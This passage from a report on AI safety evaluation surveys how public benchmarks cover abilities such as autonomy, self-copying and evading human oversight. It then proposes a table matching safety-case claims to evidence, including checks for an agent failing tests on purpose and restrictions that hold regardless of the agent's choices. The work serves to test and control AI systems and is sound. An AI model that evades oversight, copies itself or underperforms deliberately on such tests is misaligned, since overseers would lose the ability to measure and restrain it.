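Small causal tasks are most useful for testing the methods that safety researchers rely on. If a probe or an extraction method can't find a causal graph that researchers built themselves, researchers shouldn't trust it on a deployed agent. Success in a small task is a reason to try the method on something larger, but deciding whether to deploy a particular system requires evidence from conditions much closer to its actual use.

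### What public benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks for general AI systems cover safety-relevant abilities unevenly. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A language model sorted the questions, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. These are some of the counts:

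| Ability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The researchers matched 844 questions to loss of control, but 813 of these were filed under "misalignment with human intent" and mostly tested knowledge of ethical theories. The Code's list has no separate entry for causal or world models, so the table can't show how well benchmarks cover them.

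The zeros are less surprising than they look, because all six benchmarks consist of questions and answers, many of them from exams. Caban cites the result as if it applied to all public benchmarks, which it doesn't. Li and colleagues list 40 benchmarks that test the safety of agents' behaviour, including six that are mainly about autonomy and control. One of these autonomy and control benchmarks, RepliBench, tests whether agents can copy themselves.

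These newer benchmarks also have gaps. Of the 40, 34 run in a simplified test environment, and none focuses mainly on robustness, such as whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rephrases its task. When Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks, they found no evidence that the rankings agreed (W = 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). The benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, so their rankings need not agree, but a good result on one is a poor guide to results on the others.

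Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks defined in advance. Only five test for failures that are well known in machine learning but rarely treated as safety problems, such as the drop in performance when conditions differ from training. Tests of causal world models could help fill this gap. The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely on pass or fail rates, which don't distinguish a minor failure from a catastrophic one.

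*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines items from 19 public benchmarks and groups them under the EU's four systemic risks, including loss of control. Its developers used their own judgement to link each benchmark to specific harms and those harms to a risk. The grouping makes results easier to find, but it doesn't change the limits on what a high or low score can show.

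### Matching claims to evidence

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that developers report evidence about abilities, robustness and governance separately instead of combining it into one safety score. A safety case should also separate claims about what an agent can do, what it will do and what others can prevent it from doing.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes arguments that a system can't cause serious harm from arguments that restrictions keep it from using a dangerous ability. For the second type, developers can assume that the agent has a good world model and test whether the restrictions still hold, so they don't have to prove that it lacks one. A high benchmark score then gives them a minimum for the ability they should assume.

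The table below is this report's own proposal. It lists the minimum evidence needed for each claim, but a high-stakes decision may require more.

| Claim in a safety case | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can plan in a certain kind of system | High scores on new systems of that kind, clearly above those of reference agents without the ability |
| The agent infers causal structure and doesn't just remember the effects of its actions | Correct answers about untried combinations of interventions, after designers have removed known shortcuts |
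| The agent can't plan well enough to cause a certain harm | Low scores in conditions close to deployment, despite serious attempts to raise them; checks for deliberate failure; a second, independent method |
| The agent will avoid a certain action after a known change | Direct tests of that change, or records in which the new condition was already common, together with evidence about the agent's goal |
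| The agent will cause no serious harm after a change that nobody has specified | Restrictions that work whatever the agent chooses; its past behaviour is not enough |
| An extracted model is the one the agent acts on | Correct predictions of new choices, especially where other plausible models predict different ones |
| A world model is accurate enough to verify plans | Accurate predictions of real interventions, with separate error limits for rare, harmful outcomes |
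| The agent pursues the intended goal | Choices in several environments where other plausible goals would favour different actions, together with evidence about its world model |
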